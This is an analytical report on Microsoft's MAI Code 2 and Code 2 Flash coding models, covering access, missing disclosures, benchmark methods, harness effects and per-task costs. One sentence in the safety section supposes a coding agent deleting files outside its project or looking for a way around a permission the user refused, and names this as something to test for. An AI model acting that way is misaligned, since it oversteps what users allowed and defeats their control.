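Microsoft's small coding models have not stayed in Copilot for long. MAI-Code-1-Flash lasted 100 days. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) gave users 30 days to move to the model's successor, which will have lasted 129 days. A team that tests each model on its own code before adopting it has to repeat those tests about every four months. Developers who downloaded the local version of 1.1 Flash have more control because their copy does not depend on Microsoft's servers.

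GitHub's status page notice *Degraded Availability for MAI Code 2 Flash in Copilot* (2026) reported a problem with Flash on November 18, the day after its release.

### Access outside Copilot

Companies that want to build a model into their own software usually need access outside Copilot, which Microsoft sells through Microsoft Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026), Flash is in Foundry as a limited-access preview, an early version open only to some customers. MAI Code 2 was not part of that preview. Foundry's catalogue also has an entry from Microsoft AI for the older 1.1 Flash.

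Microsoft also promised to bring both models to five outside platforms, OpenRouter, Vercel, Hermes, OpenCode and Kilo. OpenRouter and Vercel give developers access to many companies' models through a single connection, while the other three are agent programs with their own harnesses. Microsoft set no dates, and no launch on any of the five is confirmed. TrustList lists MAI Code 2 as available only in Copilot, and Flash as available in Copilot and the Foundry preview.

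Microsoft trained the first generation in Copilot's harness and ran its November benchmarks in Copilot CLI. If Microsoft trained the Code 2 models the same way, some of their performance may depend on Copilot's tools and instructions. Developers could measure how much by running the same tasks in Copilot and in OpenCode or Kilo.

### Custom versions and MAI Work Flash

Microsoft also uses Code 2 Flash as a base for other models. It trained one such model, MAI Work Flash, for its Microsoft 365 office products and Fabric IQ, a part of its data platform that helps AI agents interpret business data. Office work resembles programming in that an agent updating a spreadsheet also reads files, calls tools and checks results, and it often writes short pieces of code to do the calculations.

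Customers can get custom versions of the models. Microsoft AI quotes a telecommunications company on its Code 2 product page that used a custom version of Flash to analyse its 5G network. The company says this version outperforms GPT-6.1 Sol on standard analysis "while being 50x cheaper". The company also praises the larger MAI Code 2 for more complex work, but gives no figure.

The statement is a testimonial that Microsoft selected, with no description of the tasks, the measure of quality or how the company calculated cost. The ratio is also well above the one in Microsoft's own tests. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026) gives average costs of 5.2 cents per task for Flash and 76.1 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol, a ratio of about 15, though the two averages cover slightly different sets of benchmarks. A larger saving is possible on a narrow job, because a model trained on one company's network data may need shorter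 instructions and less reasoning than a general model. But the figure would then describe that job, not the standard version of Flash that developers get in Copilot.

A second testimonial, from a developer of automated-driving software, is more specific. The company follows MISRA, a coding standard for reliable software in vehicles, and trained Flash further on its own past MISRA repairs. In cases where people had to rework repairs from the company's existing, more expensive models, the customised Flash produced a repair that was ready to merge 44 percent of the time, at less than a tenth of the cost.

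That result covers only the cases where the other models had fallen short. Suppose the company had 1,000 faults and the existing models' repairs needed rework in 100 of them. Flash would have handled 44 of those 100, but its record on the other 900 would be unknown, and it might have failed on some that the larger models got right. The comparison also favored Flash if the company had not trained the other models on the same repair history. The testimonial is therefore better evidence for training a small model on a company's own data than for the quality of the version of Flash that Copilot users get.

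### Technical and safety disclosures

Microsoft published a model card (a document that describes a model's design, training and testing) and a separate summary of the training data for each of the two first-generation models. It appears to have published no model card, data summary or technical report for either Code 2 model. Its announcement of the Code 2 models gives no context window or licence, according to TrustList.

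The sizes of the two models are unknown. 송, citing the website Fello AI, reports that Flash costs about a tenth as much per token as MAI Code 2. This suggests a large difference in size or in the computing each token requires, but price is a poor measure of either, since Microsoft cut its price in August with almost no change in the number of parameters.

The missing context window size matters most for the claim about reasoning over whole repositories. The earlier models could take in 256K tokens. At roughly ten tokens per line of code, that is about 25,000 lines, and many companies have projects several times larger. An agent can handle these by searching the project and opening only the relevant files. A larger window would let it keep more files in context at once, which helps when a change in one file affects code in twenty others.

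A model knows little about software released after its training data ends. Both earlier models had data up to December 2025. Developers who use a library that changed in 2026 would want to know whether the new models' training data covers the change, or whether they need to supply the documentation themselves. The end date also affects how to interpret benchmark scores, because a model may have been trained on some of the answers if the tasks and solutions were public before that date.

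The Code 2 models have no data summary like the one for 1.1 Flash, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft built them on MAI-Thinking-1 too, or whether other companies' models contributed to their training.

Microsoft may still publish a summary of the training data. EU law requires this of developers of general-purpose AI models, and the earlier cards give an EU release date and name a Microsoft subsidiary in Ireland as the company's EU representative.

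Both first-generation cards name the same three sets of safety tests: CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo. Microsoft AI used them to assess whether a model withstands security threats and avoids writing vulnerable code, but the cards give no scores. For the Code 2 models, Microsoft has not publicly named any safety tests. It may well have run the same ones, since the earlier cards describe a structured release process.

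Part of that process tested the earlier models with safety classifiers and filters switched on, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. Results from such tests apply to the service as a whole and may not hold on an outside platform with different filters or none. If Microsoft opens the Code 2 models on the five promised platforms, users there will need to know which protections belong to the model and which to Copilot.

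In September, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for MAI models, which include both coding models. Such a code states how a developer intends its models to behave. To show that a coding agent follows it, Microsoft would have to publish tests of what the model does with real tools, such as whether it deletes files outside the project or looks for a way around a permission the user refused.

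### The generations compared

The table sets the four models side by side as of early December 2026.

| | MAI-Code-1-Flash | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | MAI Code 2 Flash | MAI Code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2 | August 11 | November 17 | November 17 |
| Purpose | Quick everyday coding | Quick everyday coding, including work from images | Explanations, targeted edits, routine fixes | Deep debugging, multi-file changes, refactoring, user interfaces |
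| Parameters | 137 billion, 5 billion active | 138 billion, 5 billion active | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Inputs | Text | Text and images | Text, probably images | Text, probably images |
| Context window | 256K tokens | 256K tokens | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Access | Left Copilot on September 10 | Copilot until December 18; download; Foundry catalogue | Copilot, including Free and Student plans; limited preview in Foundry | Copilot, from the Pro plan upward |
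| Main coding tests | SWE-Bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual; Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-Bench Verified; Terminal-Bench 2.1; tests of building web pages | DeepSWE 1.1; Terminal-Bench 2.1; SWE-Atlas | DeepSWE 1.1; Terminal-Bench 2.1; SWE-Atlas; FrontierCode 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7% (VS Code harness) | 62.9% (VS Code harness) | No separate score | 84.6% (Copilot CLI) |
| Named safety tests | CyberBench, CyberSecEval, SecRepo | CyberBench, CyberSecEval, SecRepo | None known | None known |

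The entry on images is uncertain. In November GitHub referred readers to Microsoft's announcement for details of "the model's vision support" but did not specify which of the two models it meant. The sentence may be left over from August, when GitHub used almost the same one for 1.1 Flash. Both models probably accept images, however, because Microsoft had already added image input to the small model in August, and a model for user interfaces would be much less useful if developers could not show it a screenshot.

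Most of the published scores cannot be compared across the generations because Microsoft changed the tests. Of the four benchmarks it used in November, only Terminal-Bench had also been used for the first generation. MAI Code 1.1 Flash passed 72.6 percent of SWE-Bench Verified and its successor averages 61.0 percent on the November tests, but the lower score does not mean the successor is worse.

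Microsoft also changed how it reports efficiency. In June and August it gave the average tokens per task, but in November it gave the average cost in dollars, so the November figures do not show whether the new Flash uses fewer tokens than the old one.

### Terminal-Bench as a bridge

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the only test with scores for both generations, but only the two older models were tested in the same harness, which was based on Visual Studio Code. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports a score of 84.6 percent for MAI Code 2, which Microsoft measured in Copilot CLI at the model's maximum reasoning level.

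That is 21.7 points above the 62.9 percent of 1.1 Flash. The new harness and the reasoning setting probably explain part of this, since a command-line harness may suit a benchmark about command lines and more reasoning often helps. But the gap is much larger than the unexplained 3.2-point shift in Claude Haiku 4.5's SWE-Bench Verified score over the summer, so MAI Code 2 is very probably better at this kind of work than 1.1 Flash. Because MAI Code 2 belongs to a larger class, the gap doesn't measure how much Microsoft's small models improved.

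For that, the score of Code 2 Flash would be the right one, and Microsoft has published it only as part of an average. According to 吴, Flash averaged 61.0 percent over DeepSWE 1.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Atlas, so its three scores add up to 183. MAI Code 2 scored 73.2 percent on DeepSWE and 43.1 percent on SWE-Atlas, 116.3 in all. If the small model did no better than the large one on these two tests, its Terminal-Bench score must be at least

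183 − 116.3 = 66.7 percent

which is 3.8 points above 1.1 Flash. The true figure could be considerably higher, because Flash may well have scored below MAI Code 2 on the other two tests. At the lower end, however, the new harness alone could account for the gain. The published numbers therefore suggest that Flash improved on its predecessor but leave open by how much.

The same figures allow a firmer comparison between the two new models. News reports give averages of 63.2 percent for MAI Code 2 and 61.0 percent for Flash, which makes the larger model look barely better. But the first average includes a fourth benchmark, FrontierCode, on which MAI Code 2 scored 52.0 percent and which is missing from the average for Flash. On the three tests that both averages include, MAI Code 2 scored

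(73.2 + 84.6 + 43.1) ÷ 3 = 67.0 percent

so the real gap is six points. Averages over whole benchmarks also say little about where the smaller model falls behind. Six points could mean slightly worse results on everything, or similar results on easy tasks and much worse ones on the multi-file work that Microsoft reserves for MAI Code 2.

Developers can easily test the old Flash against the new one until December 18, while both are in Copilot, by giving them the same tasks in the same harness with the same settings. After that, outsiders will have to use other copies of 1.1 Flash, such as the compressed version for personal computers, which may perform slightly differently from the model in Copilot.

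## The benchmark results against OpenAI and Anthropic models

Microsoft claims that, averaged over four coding benchmarks, MAI Code 2 reaches 98 percent of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96 percent of that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmarks are DeepSWE 1.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Atlas and FrontierCode 1.1. According to 송, Microsoft picked them because they best reflect how people use Copilot. The three that Microsoft had not used before differ considerably in what they require of a model.

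### DeepSWE 1.1

Datacurve built DeepSWE to test agents on programming jobs that take hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, counts 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* lists the languages as TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. The agent gets written instructions and a copy of the project from one point in its history, then works alone in an isolated environment without internet access.

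The real fixes behind SWE-Bench are public, so companies can collect them as training data. Datacurve wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model is less likely to have been trained on the answers. Models trained after Datacurve released the tasks could still have had the answers in their training data.

The gift-card feature for the online shop would make a good DeepSWE task. After the agent finished, a hidden program written for that task might place an order, pay half of it with a gift card, cancel it and check both refunds. Any design that returned the right amounts would pass. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* contrasts these purpose-built checks with the usual practice of reusing the tests from an existing fix, which may reject a correct solution because its code is organised differently.

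The reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, one of the benchmarks Microsoft used in June. Datacurve also audited SWE-Bench Pro's grading and found 8 percent false positives (wrong solutions accepted) and 25 percent false negatives (correct solutions rejected). Datacurve has an interest in finding fault with a competing benchmark, but errors on that scale would be a good reason for Microsoft to switch.

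Version 1.1 kept the tasks but changed the grading (*DeepSWE v1.1*, 2026). The grader now takes only the code the agent committed (saved to the project's history) and runs it in a clean environment, so a solution that depends on something extra the agent installed on its own machine should fail. Datacurve also removed tests that passed or failed at random. Pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

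### SWE-Atlas

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built SWE-Atlas to test the parts of a programmer's job that bug-fixing benchmarks leave out. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) describes these as understanding a system before changing it, checking that it still behaves correctly, and keeping its structure sound as it grows. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) divides the 284 tasks into 124 questions about codebases, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks. The task instructions are deliberately incomplete because real requests usually are.

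Many of the questions require the agent to run the software as well as read it. In one example from Scale AI's *SWE-Atlas QnA*, a user has started the storage program MinIO with four data directories and wants to know how it behaves. A correct answer must give MinIO's actual response to a health check, including the number of disks it needs before it accepts new data. In another, a newcomer to the terminal program kitty asks how it copies files efficiently over a remote connection, and the agent has to build kitty from its source code to find out. According to *SWE-Atlas QnA*, experts wrote a reference answer for each question, and a rubric lists the points the agent's answer has to cover.

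For test writing, the grader plants faults in the code and checks whether the agent's tests catch them. The refactoring tasks involve twice as many changed lines and 1.7 times as many file edits as SWE-Bench Pro, according to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*. In the online shop, a similar task would be to split an oversized checkout file into smaller parts without changing what any customer pays. An agent could keep every price correct and still lose marks for leaving the old functions in the code, because the rubric also covers maintainability.

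### FrontierCode 1.1

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, created FrontierCode to test whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. They also decided what counts as acceptable in their project.

The grading combines tests with a weighted rubric. Some of the criteria are blockers, and a change that fails one of them scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the published score is the average of five attempts. Suppose an agent meets criteria worth 80 percent of the rubric in four attempts but breaks an existing feature in the fifth, which is a blocker. Its score for the task is

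(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.64

Cognition also reports a separate pass rate, in which each attempt simply passes or fails.

Hyrax (2026) describes two of the checks. One measures the size and location of the change, so an agent that tidies neighbouring code while fixing a fault can lose marks even if the tidying is correct. The other runs the agent's tests on the original, faulty code. If the tests pass there, they don't detect the fault. A test that reloads the shop's checkout page but never verifies the total would fail this check.

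Agents may use the internet, but they score zero on an attempt if they look up the solution. The full benchmark has 150 tasks, and the main score covers the hardest 100.

### Copilot CLI, maximum reasoning and no subagents

Microsoft ran three of the four benchmarks on MSBench, its own platform for testing models, with Copilot CLI as the harness. The fourth is probably FrontierCode, since Microsoft also left it out of the average for Code 2 Flash. All models ran at their maximum reasoning setting and without subagents, which the main agent can start to handle part of a job.

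Using one harness for every model and no subagents simplifies the comparison by removing differences between the runs. The maximum reasoning setting is not entirely neutral, however. According to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, Cognition's best result for Opus 5.5 came at medium effort, and its result for GPT-6.1 Sol also used medium effort. A model that reasons for longer may overthink an easy step or hit a time limit. It also uses more tokens, so the setting affects the cost per task as well as the score.

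### Two wins and two losses

Aleinikov gives Microsoft's scores for MAI Code 2 and Claude Opus 5.5 on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% | −2.1 |

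GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1 percent. Microsoft's two percentages follow from these averages:

63.2 ÷ 64.1 = 98.6 percent

63.2 ÷ 65.3 = 96.8 percent

Microsoft rounded both down, slightly to its own disadvantage.

The average weights each benchmark equally, so MAI Code 2's leads on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench make up for most of its deficit on the other two. The model is better than Opus 5.5 at some kinds of work and clearly worse at others. Its score ranges from 75 percent of Opus 5.5's on SWE-Atlas to 107 percent on Terminal-Bench, and is not 96 percent on any single benchmark.

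The result also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Without SWE-Atlas, MAI Code 2 would average 69.9 percent, ahead of Opus 5.5's 67.9. Without Terminal-Bench, it would average 56.1 percent compared with 60.8, or 92 percent of Opus 5.5's performance. Counting every task equally would also hurt MAI Code 2, because the full SWE-Atlas has two and a half times as many tasks as DeepSWE.

The difference from GPT-6.1 Sol is 0.9 points, too small to rank the two models. Most of the top scores on Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard have a margin of error of 2 points or slightly more. If the other benchmarks are about as uncertain, the average of four scores could easily be off by a point. The gap may also be small because larger differences in both directions offset each other, as they do with Opus 5.5.

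Cognition measured GPT-6.1 Sol at 50.2 percent on FrontierCode 1.1, according to LLM Reference. If Sol scored about the same in Microsoft's comparison, it was slightly behind MAI Code 2 on that benchmark and would need about 68.7 percent on the other three to reach its average of 64.1. MAI Code 2 averaged 67.0 on those three. This estimate combines results from two different set-ups and could be off by a few points.

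### The gap on SWE-Atlas

On SWE-Atlas, MAI Code 2 did not complete 56.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 42.5 percent for Opus 5.5, so a developer would have had to correct or redo about a third more tasks with MAI Code 2.

MAI Code 2 has its weakest result relative to Opus 5.5 on SWE-Atlas, which tests reasoning about whole repositories and refactoring. Microsoft recommends the model for the first, and GitHub recommends it for the second. The model might still be good value for this work, but the average of 96 percent is a poor guide to its quality there.

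The combined SWE-Atlas score does not show how much of MAI Code 2's 14.4-point gap to Opus 5.5 comes from answering questions, writing tests or refactoring. If Microsoft ran all 284 tasks and counted them equally, the gap is about 41 tasks. MAI Code 2 could be 14.4 points behind in each kind of work, or 33 points behind on the 124 questions and level on the rest. A team that mostly wants refactoring therefore cannot tell from this score whether Opus 5.5 would do better at that work.

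The questions are a plausible weak point because they can require a lot of exploration before the agent can start writing an answer. In July 2026 Scale raised the step limit for newer models on these questions from 250 to 500, according to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*. Microsoft says it has not yet tuned MAI Code 2 for very long agent tasks, so the model may well settle on an answer too early.

Training may also partly explain these results. MAI Code 2 beat Opus 5.5 on the two benchmarks that programs grade by checking the result, but lost on the two that also use rubrics to judge an explanation or the quality of the code. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 with rewards from hidden tests, which give a model a lot of practice at making tests pass but little at explaining a codebase or leaving it tidy. If Microsoft trained MAI Code 2 the same way, this pattern would be expected, though four benchmarks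 are too few to prove that training caused it.

Microsoft also claims that MAI Code 2 produces changes maintainers would merge. Its score of 52.0 on FrontierCode's hard tasks partly supports this. Opus 5.5 scored 4 points higher, so MAI Code 2's advantage is the price at which it produces such changes.

### Does Copilot CLI favour Microsoft's models?

A model usually does better in its own developer's harness than in a neutral one. Terminal-Bench and Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard for codebase questions both list some models twice, and the difference between the two entries gives an idea of the size of the effect.

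| Benchmark | Model | Developer's own harness | Neutral harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | 2.7 |
| SWE-Atlas questions | GPT-5.4 | 40.8% | 36.3% | 4.5 |
| SWE-Atlas questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 3.3 |

Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports the same effect on a third benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored higher in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in a harness that offered only a command line.

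Microsoft tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models in a harness that neither of those companies built. It very probably trained MAI Code 2 in Copilot's harness, as it did with its first coding model, since in July Microsoft AI described combining data, model and harness as its general method.

If the unfamiliar harness lowered Opus 5.5's score by four points on each of the three benchmarks that Microsoft ran in Copilot CLI, correcting for this would raise its average over all four benchmarks by three points, to 68.3 percent. MAI Code 2 would then reach 93 percent of Opus 5.5's performance instead of 96 percent, and it would lose most of its lead on Terminal-Bench and nearly all of its lead on DeepSWE. MAI Code 2 would still come close to Opus 5.5 overall on this set of benchmarks, but the claim that it beats Opus 5.5 on two of them would be doubtful.

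As with the first generation, this matters little to someone choosing a model from Copilot's menu, but it matters to a company deciding between Copilot with MAI Code 2 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5.

### Outside scores for the same rivals

Vals AI, which tests models independently, reports in *Terminal-Bench 2.1* that Opus 5.5 scored 87.6 percent on that benchmark. Microsoft reports 78.7 percent. With Vals AI's result, Opus 5.5 is 3 points ahead of MAI Code 2 instead of 5.9 points behind.

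Vals AI used Terminus 2, a neutral harness from the makers of Terminal-Bench, so Anthropic's own harness can't explain the difference. The nine-point gap is also larger than any harness effect in the table above. The maximum reasoning setting may have contributed, or Opus 5.5 and Copilot CLI may work badly together. Microsoft's figure looks low because the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists the older Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.9 percent in Claude Code, and Opus 5.5 should score well above that.

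Using Vals AI's figure for Opus 5.5 instead of Microsoft's raises the model's average to 67.5 percent, and MAI Code 2's average is 94 percent of that. This comparison isn't fair either, because MAI Code 2's score still comes from Copilot CLI. A fair one would require running MAI Code 2 in Terminus 2.

Microsoft reports a FrontierCode score of 56.0 for Opus 5.5. Cognition, which made the benchmark, reports 54.6 for the model in Claude Code on the hardest 100 tasks. The scores are close enough to suggest that Microsoft used the same tasks and the weighted score. Microsoft's higher figure is also evidence that it did not consistently understate its rivals' scores.

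The public DeepSWE leaderboard uses mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple harness, so its scores are not directly comparable with Microsoft's. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists results from the leaderboard and from developers, ranging from 42.2 percent to the 79.0 percent that Meta reported for its own Muse Wonder model. MAI Code 2's 73.2 percent would fall in the upper part of that range.

Mercor's *SWE Atlas* lists 52.7 percent as the highest score on the SWE-Atlas codebase questions. Microsoft reports 57.5 percent for Opus 5.5, but that figure appears to cover all three kinds of task. MAI Code 2's 43.1 percent is respectable on a hard benchmark, and close to the 45.4 percent GPT-5.5 scored on the codebase questions when run in OpenAI's own harness.

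### Older editions of the tests

By the time Microsoft announced its results, two of the four benchmarks it used had newer editions. Vals AI had switched from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to Terminal-Bench 4.0 for new models. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Anthropic used a fourth-generation edition when it launched Opus 5.5 in September, so Anthropic's launch score cannot be compared with Microsoft's. The coding index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* also uses the newer editions.

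The top scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had become close, with Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol all between 85.8 and 87.6 percent in Vals AI's results. When the leading models solve most of a benchmark, a weaker model can score almost as high and still be much worse at harder work.

FrontierCode shows how much this can matter. Three weeks before Ignite, Cognition released version 2.0, whose reference solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines than those in version 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores on both versions for six models. The last two columns compare each model with Opus 5.5.

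| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of Opus 5.5's score, 1.1 | Share of Opus 5.5's score, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 98% | 94% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 92% | 53% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 87% | 58% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 86% | 53% |

The coding model SWE-2 scored nearly as high as Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 of the benchmark, but barely half as high on version 2.0. GPT-6 Astra, which was only 3 points ahead of SWE-2 on version 1.1, kept almost all of its standing on version 2.0.

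In Microsoft's figures, MAI Code 2 has 93 percent of Opus 5.5's score on version 1.1, about the same share as SWE-2. This result doesn't show whether MAI Code 2 would stay close to Opus 5.5 on larger tasks or fall far behind. SWE-Atlas, which also has large tasks and grades more than correctness, gives some reason to expect it to fall far behind.

Microsoft could reasonably have kept the older FrontierCode, because the new edition came out three weeks before the launch, and running and checking a benchmark on several models takes time. Microsoft also describes MAI Code 2 as a model for everyday work, which the older, easier edition may represent more realistically. But the comparison with Opus 5.5 then applies only to everyday work, and many developers choose Opus 5.5 for jobs that cheaper models can't do.

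### Code 2 Flash against GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5

Microsoft compared Flash with its rivals' small models and reported a clear win. The averages for the small models, from 吴, exclude FrontierCode, so the table also excludes it for the two larger models.

| Model | Average on the three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.4% |
| MAI Code 2 | 67.0% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | 61.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.1% |
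| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53.9% |

Flash scores 5.9 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 7.1 points higher than Haiku 5.5. It scores about 6 points lower than MAI Code 2, which is 91 percent of the larger model's score and 89 percent of Opus 5.5's.

Microsoft AI advertises 12 percent higher performance than Haiku 5.5. From the published averages, the figure is 13 percent:

61.0 ÷ 53.9 = 1.13

Microsoft may have divided the gap by its own model's score instead, which gives 12 percent.

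The reservations about the harness apply here too. If Copilot CLI lowered the rival models' scores by four points on each benchmark, Flash's lead would shrink to 1.9 points over Luna and 3.1 over Haiku 5.5, margins that another run might change. Without the rivals' scores on each benchmark, it is also unclear whether Flash leads on all three or owes its higher average to one strong result on Terminal-Bench.

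Microsoft left FrontierCode out of Flash's results, so there is no evidence on whether maintainers would accept Flash's changes. The omission makes sense because Microsoft intends Flash for small edits and FrontierCode consists of hard tasks, but Microsoft kept DeepSWE, whose 668-line solutions are just as far from that purpose. None of the three benchmarks measures what Flash is mainly for, such as quickly correcting one function or rewording an error message. The questions in SWE-Atlas come closest, because Microsoft also recommends Flash for explaining code, but they are much harder than what a developer would normally ask a small model.

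A model that does well on hard tasks can probably handle easy ones. But results on hard tasks are less useful for comparing Flash with Luna and Haiku 5.5 on easy tasks, because all three may succeed almost every time. Developers would then choose by speed and price.

### A blind comparison of user interfaces

Microsoft also compared how well MAI Code 2 and GPT-6.1 Sol build front ends, the parts of websites or programs that users see. According to TrustList, 258 annotators judged the results without knowing which model had produced them, and preferred MAI Code 2's 64 percent of the time.

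If each annotator cast one vote, the margin of error would be about 6 points, putting the true preference between 58 and 70 percent. Chance variation among voters is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The choice of tasks could matter more. If the test used only ten web pages, the votes would mostly measure which model did better on those pages, however many people voted. Microsoft has tuned MAI Code 2 for dashboards and charts, so a test with many of those would have given it an advantage.

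Who voted also matters. Microsoft AI presents the result under the heading "Preferred by developers", but TrustList calls the judges annotators, a term for people who rate or label data, often for pay. Someone rating dozens of pages in a row is more likely to go by first impressions than a professional developer, who might check how the page behaves on a small screen or open the code.

The vote covers only GPT-6.1 Sol, so it doesn't show how the model ranks against Opus 5.5. It also measures only which finished result annotators prefer, which leaves out much of what makes a front end good. Suppose both models build a sales dashboard for the online shop. One has better colours and a clearer layout but counts every order with a gift card twice. An annotator who has never seen the shop's accounts will probably vote for it.

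## What the models cost, at launch and after the promotion

Microsoft promotes both models mainly on cost and launched them at half price. According to Aleinikov, MAI Code 2 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens until May 17, 2027, when the rates double to $1.00 and $5.00.

These figures come from secondary sources. GitHub's release note refers readers to its price list without giving the rates. TrustList found no price per token in Microsoft's announcement, only cost comparisons with other models at a promotional 50 percent discount. The figures are probably right, because Dario Fadda (2026), on the Italian website Spcnet, gives the same input prices and end date as Aleinikov, and a 50 percent discount fits a price that later doubles.

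### Is Code 2 Flash cheaper than its predecessor?

The price of MAI Code 2 Flash is less certain, because TrustList found no token price for it. The best clue is 송's report, citing Fello AI, that Flash costs about a tenth as much per token as MAI Code 2. Its price would then be about $0.05 for input and $0.25 for output during the promotion, and about $0.10 and $0.50 afterwards.

The estimated list price is plausible because Microsoft charges the same price for a related model. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* gives the list price of the security model Microsoft announced the same day as $0.10 for input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna has the same three rates in Copilot.

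The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. Those for the first generation and for other companies' models come from GitHub's price lists.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash (June) | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash (August) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash, promotional (estimate) | 0.05 | Unknown | 0.25 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash, list (estimate) | 0.10 | Unknown | 0.50 |
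| MAI Code 2, promotional | 0.50 | Unknown | 2.50 |
| MAI Code 2, list | 1.00 | Unknown | 5.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, input up to 100K tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer input | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.50 |

If the estimate is right, Code 2 Flash is cheaper than its predecessor, MAI Code 1.1 Flash. Its input tokens cost a quarter as much during the promotion and half as much afterwards. But the estimate could be half the true price if Fello AI compared Flash's promotional price with MAI Code 2's list price. Flash would then cost $0.20 for input and $1.00 for output after the promotion, still no more than 1.1 Flash costs.

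MAI Code 2 costs more than any version of 1.1 Flash did. A developer who switches to it when 1.1 Flash leaves Copilot on December 18 will pay two and a half times as much per input token until May, and five times as much from then on.

Subscribers on older annual plans pay by the request instead of by the token. For them, each request to 1.1 Flash counts as a quarter of a premium request, according to GitHub. The November release note has no such figure for the Code 2 models.

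### Microsoft's cost per task

Microsoft bases its advertised savings on the average cost per benchmark task at promotional prices. Fadda lists the six averages. Those for the two small rivals are for Flash's three benchmarks, and the others are for MAI Code 2's four.

| Model | Cost per task | Microsoft's model costs | Microsoft's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | $0.309 | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.761 | 40.6% of this | About 40% |
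| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.306 | 4.9% of this | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | $0.052 | | |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.080 | 65% of this | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.319 | 16.3% of this | 20% |

Three of the four claims follow from the averages with ordinary rounding. For Haiku 5.5, Microsoft claims a smaller saving than its own figures show, perhaps because it wanted a round number.

Microsoft AI describes the percentages in the table as shares of the "price", but they depend on how many tokens each model used as well as the price per token. MAI Code 2's price per token is 25 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 12.5 percent of Opus 5.5's.

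The model's bill is only part of what a change costs. Many teams also have Copilot review an agent's work, and GitHub estimates that a review at the "balanced" level costs $1.50 on average, whichever model wrote the code. With that review included, a task costs $1.81 with MAI Code 2 and $2.26 with GPT-6.1 Sol, so the saving from using MAI Code 2 falls from 59 percent to 20 percent.

### Cheaper tokens or fewer tokens?

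The cost of a task is roughly the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much per token as MAI Code 2, for input and output alike, but 20.4 times as much per task:

6.306 ÷ 0.309 = 20.4 = 8 × 2.55

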